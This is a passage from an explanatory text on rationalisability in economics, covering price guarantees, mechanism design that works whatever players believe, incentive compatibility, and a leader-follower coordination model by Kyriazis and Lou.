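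Guesnerie also argues that credible government policy can narrow the range of possible prices. Suppose the government guarantees the farmers a price of at least 3. They will then grow at least 6 units, so the price cannot exceed 6. The guarantee reduces the range from 0–12 to 3–6, which still includes prices other than the equilibrium price of 4.

Researchers later applied the same test to larger economic questions, including whether speculators stabilise prices, how well markets pool information, and whether people who plan far ahead can foresee the economy's path. In some cases, the results differ considerably from the standard conclusions.

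### Designing rules that work whatever players expect

Someone who designs an auction, a contract or a voting procedure chooses the game that other people will play. In implementation theory, a branch of economics, a set of rules succeeds if every outcome allowed by the chosen solution concept is one the designer wants. A permissive concept allows more outcomes, so it is a harder test, and rules that pass it offer a stronger guarantee.

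Suppose a designer wants the players in Bernheim's four-by-four game to choose a2 and b2. That outcome is already the only Nash equilibrium, but rationalisability allows eight others. She can rule these out by fining player A 3 for choosing a1 or a3. With the fine, a2 gives A more than a1 or a3 whatever B does. Against b3, for example, a1 now gives A 4 instead of 7, while a2 still gives 5. Elimination removes a4 as before, so A must choose a2 and never pays the fine, and B's best response is b2.

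Designers rarely know the players' payoffs, so they need rules that work for any preferences the players might have. In 2011, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux studied goals that specify one outcome for each set of preferences. They found that achieving such a goal in rationalisable strategies requires a stricter version of a condition that Eric Maskin had shown to be necessary for achieving it in Nash equilibrium.

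Suppose a town wants to build a park if its residents have one set of preferences and a pool if they have another. The residents know their preferences, but the town has to ask. If they all falsely report the preferences that lead to a park, at least one of them must have a reason to object, perhaps by asking for a library. Maskin's condition requires that someone prefer the library to the park when the report is false but not when it is true. But if she were indifferent between the two when the report was true, asking for the library would still be a best response. Rationalisability would then allow it, and the town might not get the park it wanted. She must therefore strictly prefer the park in that case.

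Players may also have private information about themselves, such as how much an object is worth to them. A designer who relies on equilibrium can then achieve only incentive-compatible goals, under which no player can gain by acting as if they had different information when everyone else acts on their true information. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) examines when this restriction still applies if the designer does not assume equilibrium. The restriction applies under a wide class of solution concepts for goals that specify a single outcome in each case.

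The incentive compatibility requirement applies under rationalisability. Suppose the rules ensure that all rationalisable play leads to the intended outcome. A bidder who values an object at 8 chooses a best response to some belief about the others' rationalisable strategies. If she instead did what a bidder with a value of 5 might do, she would receive the outcome intended for that bidder. This cannot be better for her, because she was already choosing a best response. The goal is therefore incentive compatible, even though nobody had to predict anyone else's choice correctly.

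*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* extends the revenue equivalence theorem in the same way. The extension covers only rules that guarantee one outcome for each set of values. This excludes the first-price auction, where rationalisable bids can lead to many outcomes. The extension is therefore consistent with the earlier result that a first-price auction can raise almost nothing when bidders have incorrect beliefs.

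The argument above fails if the designer would accept any of several outcomes, because a player can then expect one acceptable outcome while the others' choices lead to a different one. In that case, incentive compatibility is necessary only under assumptions close to correct beliefs. So although a permissive solution concept makes the designer's task harder when she has one exact goal, it can free her from the incentive compatibility requirement when she has several acceptable ones.

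### Covering every equilibrium at once

Some researchers care mainly about equilibrium but use rationalisability because finding every equilibrium is too difficult. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023) studies a leader who decides whether to act, for example by investing or by attacking a currency, before a group of followers make the same choice. Anyone who acts gets θ − 1 plus the share of the others who act, and anyone who does not gets 0. The leader knows θ, while each follower has only a noisy private signal of it. Everyone would gain from acting together whenever θ is positive.

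With two followers and θ equal to 0.1, each person gets 0.1 if all three act. But a follower who sees the leader act and expects the other follower to hold back would expect to get 0.1 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.4 from acting. The leader would get −0.9 if she acted and neither follower joined her.

The group does better when the followers are poorly informed. If the noise in their signals is above a certain level, the only rationalisable outcome is that the leader acts whenever θ is positive and the followers copy her. A poorly informed follower learns a lot from seeing the leader act, because it tells him that θ is positive and might be large, whereas a well-informed follower learns little and worries more about what the other follower will do. With two followers whose signals are almost perfectly accurate, the leader can justify holding back for any θ from 0 up to about ¼.

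Kyriazis and Lou chose rationalisability because it gives the best possible bound on equilibrium outcomes. In models where people receive signals and decide whether to act, researchers often consider only equilibria in which people act if their signal is above some threshold, because more complicated ones are hard to describe. When only one outcome is rationalisable, there cannot be any other equilibrium, however complicated.

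This reasoning can fail when players move in turn, because strong rationalisability can exclude equilibria, as it did when Rowena had an outside option. Kyriazis and Lou use directed rationalisability, which restricts beliefs to those that fit the known pattern of signals. They report that in their model it gives the same results as interim correlated rationalisability applied to complete plans, which never excludes an equilibrium, so the bound holds.

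Permissiveness helps with the positive result, since success under every rationalisable strategy means success in every equilibrium. But it makes the negative result harder to interpret, because a leader who can justify holding back may be relying on wrong beliefs. Further work is needed to show that she would hold back in an equilibrium.
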